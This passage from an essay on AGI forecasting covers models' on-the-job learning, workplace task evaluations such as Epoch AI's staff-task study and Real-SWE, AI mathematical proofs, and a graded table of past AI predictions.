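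The copying argument assumes only that a system learns less efficiently than people, not that it can't learn at all. A model that has practised 100,000 skills brings strong prior knowledge to the next one, and may need only an example or a page of instructions in its input to learn it. Advance training and fast learning therefore support each other. The argument gives strong reason to expect machines to do a large part of existing work, but weaker reason to expect them to do whole jobs in which something unusual happens every day.

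### From tests to jobs

Private software is a useful test because companies' code requires many of the same programming skills, but each company's code is different. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) gave leading models ten tasks from companies' private code, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The models could program well, but they also had to find and follow each company's own rules. The exact figure means little because there were only ten tasks, and Specific Labs chose them itself.

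Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. It graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October the best-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

Hong and her colleagues stress that a result that meets 65% of its requirements is still a failed task, because a person has to find and fix every mistake. The models were better at clearly defined work such as programming than at picking up patterns from examples. When the researchers asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch AI's style, it produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, whereas the staff designer's chart was clean and simple.

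That chart shows that broad ability does not automatically bring fast learning. The model had many examples in its input and could almost certainly have stated the usual advice about good charts, but it did not work out what the examples had in common. A new designer would probably have done so after seeing a few.

Newer models did better in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's index of test scores. None of the six models in the study met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

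The study covers one small organisation with high standards, so other employers might already accept work that Epoch AI would reject. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. The finding of "none of the tasks" is therefore partly due to which tasks were left. The study is still good evidence that test scores are a poor guide to how close a model is to doing a job.

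The year's mathematical proofs show how much checking helps. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt. In 500 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If a computer can check every attempt, the 495 or so failures use only computing time. But if a model has a 1% chance of producing an excellent chart, someone has to look through hundreds of charts to find one, and a model that prefers its own bad work cannot do this.

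Developers can also use the checker in training, since it supplies a reward for every attempt. This makes mathematics unusually well suited to current methods, despite its difficulty for people. The proofs are conclusive evidence that AI can produce important new ideas, because the answers to open problems could not have been in the training data. They are much weaker evidence that AI can learn a new kind of task without feedback on whether it has succeeded.

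### Earlier forecasts that failed

People have been wrong about AI in both directions, but not at random:

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965: machines will do any work a person can do within 20 years | They could do very little of it by 1985 | Much too early |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI will be better within five years | Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021 | Too early |
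| Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It was not | Too early |
| Sam Altman: AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Not to the extent he suggested | Too early |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI will solve a problem like the Clay Institute's in about 2054 (median) | AI appears to have done so in September 2026, but the solution still awaits formal validation | About 28 years too late, if the solution is correct |
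| Expert and public forecasters, 2025: AI will still be far from solving FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too late |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the predictions by Hinton, Musk and Altman as misses, along with one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. The only one of its five settled forecasts to come true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Todd concludes almost the opposite, that nearly everyone underestimated AI. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months.

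The two sources differ partly because they chose different forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger collects the predictions that get the most attention, which are rarely cautious. Todd mostly looks at 18 months of panel forecasts about test scores and other numbers.

Forecasts about tests mostly underestimated the pace of progress, while those about machines taking over whole jobs mostly overestimated it. This fits the difference between Epoch AI's work tasks and the mathematical proofs. Revenue is an exception, since superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Customers will evidently pay a lot for systems that help with part of a job. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on total output or employment by now.

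This record is a reason to doubt any claim that AI cannot soon pass a particular test. It is little help in judging Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts, which concern the full range of human abilities. Nearly all past forecasts of that kind gave dates that were too early, but the people who made them had no machines that could write programs or prove theorems.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

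Researchers could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Suppose that at the end of 2027 a system can do almost any desk task as well as a typical adult. It keeps good notes, but it needs thousands of attempts to learn anything it cannot write down, and it has never produced an original scientific theory. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would say that AGI had arrived years earlier. Legg might count it as Minimal AGI, depending on how much weight he gave its learning. Hassabis would not call it AGI, and Sutskever would say that the main problem was still unsolved.

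Other disagreements are factual, and experiments could settle them. Sutskever and Todd differ over whether the methods of recent years will keep making models better at unfamiliar tasks. If those methods do, each new model should need fewer examples than the last to learn an organisation's house style or a company's private code, without special training. If test scores rise but the number of examples needed does not fall, Sutskever was right about the cause of the problem.

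LeCun and the companies that build language models disagree about whether a model can acquire a lasting memory and a reliable understanding of the physical world without a new design. Sutton's doubts about fixed weights raise a similar question. Researchers could test a system by giving it a real job for three months, letting it keep notes of any kind, and comparing its work in the last week with its work in the first. A new employee normally improves a lot in that time. In the board-game experiments, which are a small version of this test, models have so far improved only modestly.

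The copying argument depends on how often people at work meet something that nobody could have trained a machine for in advance. Employers will find out how often this happens as they hand tasks over to machines. If people have to step in less often mainly because companies keep training their models on more tasks, copying accounts for most of the improvement. If the need for help also falls quickly in workplaces that no developer has ever studied, the machines are learning on the job.
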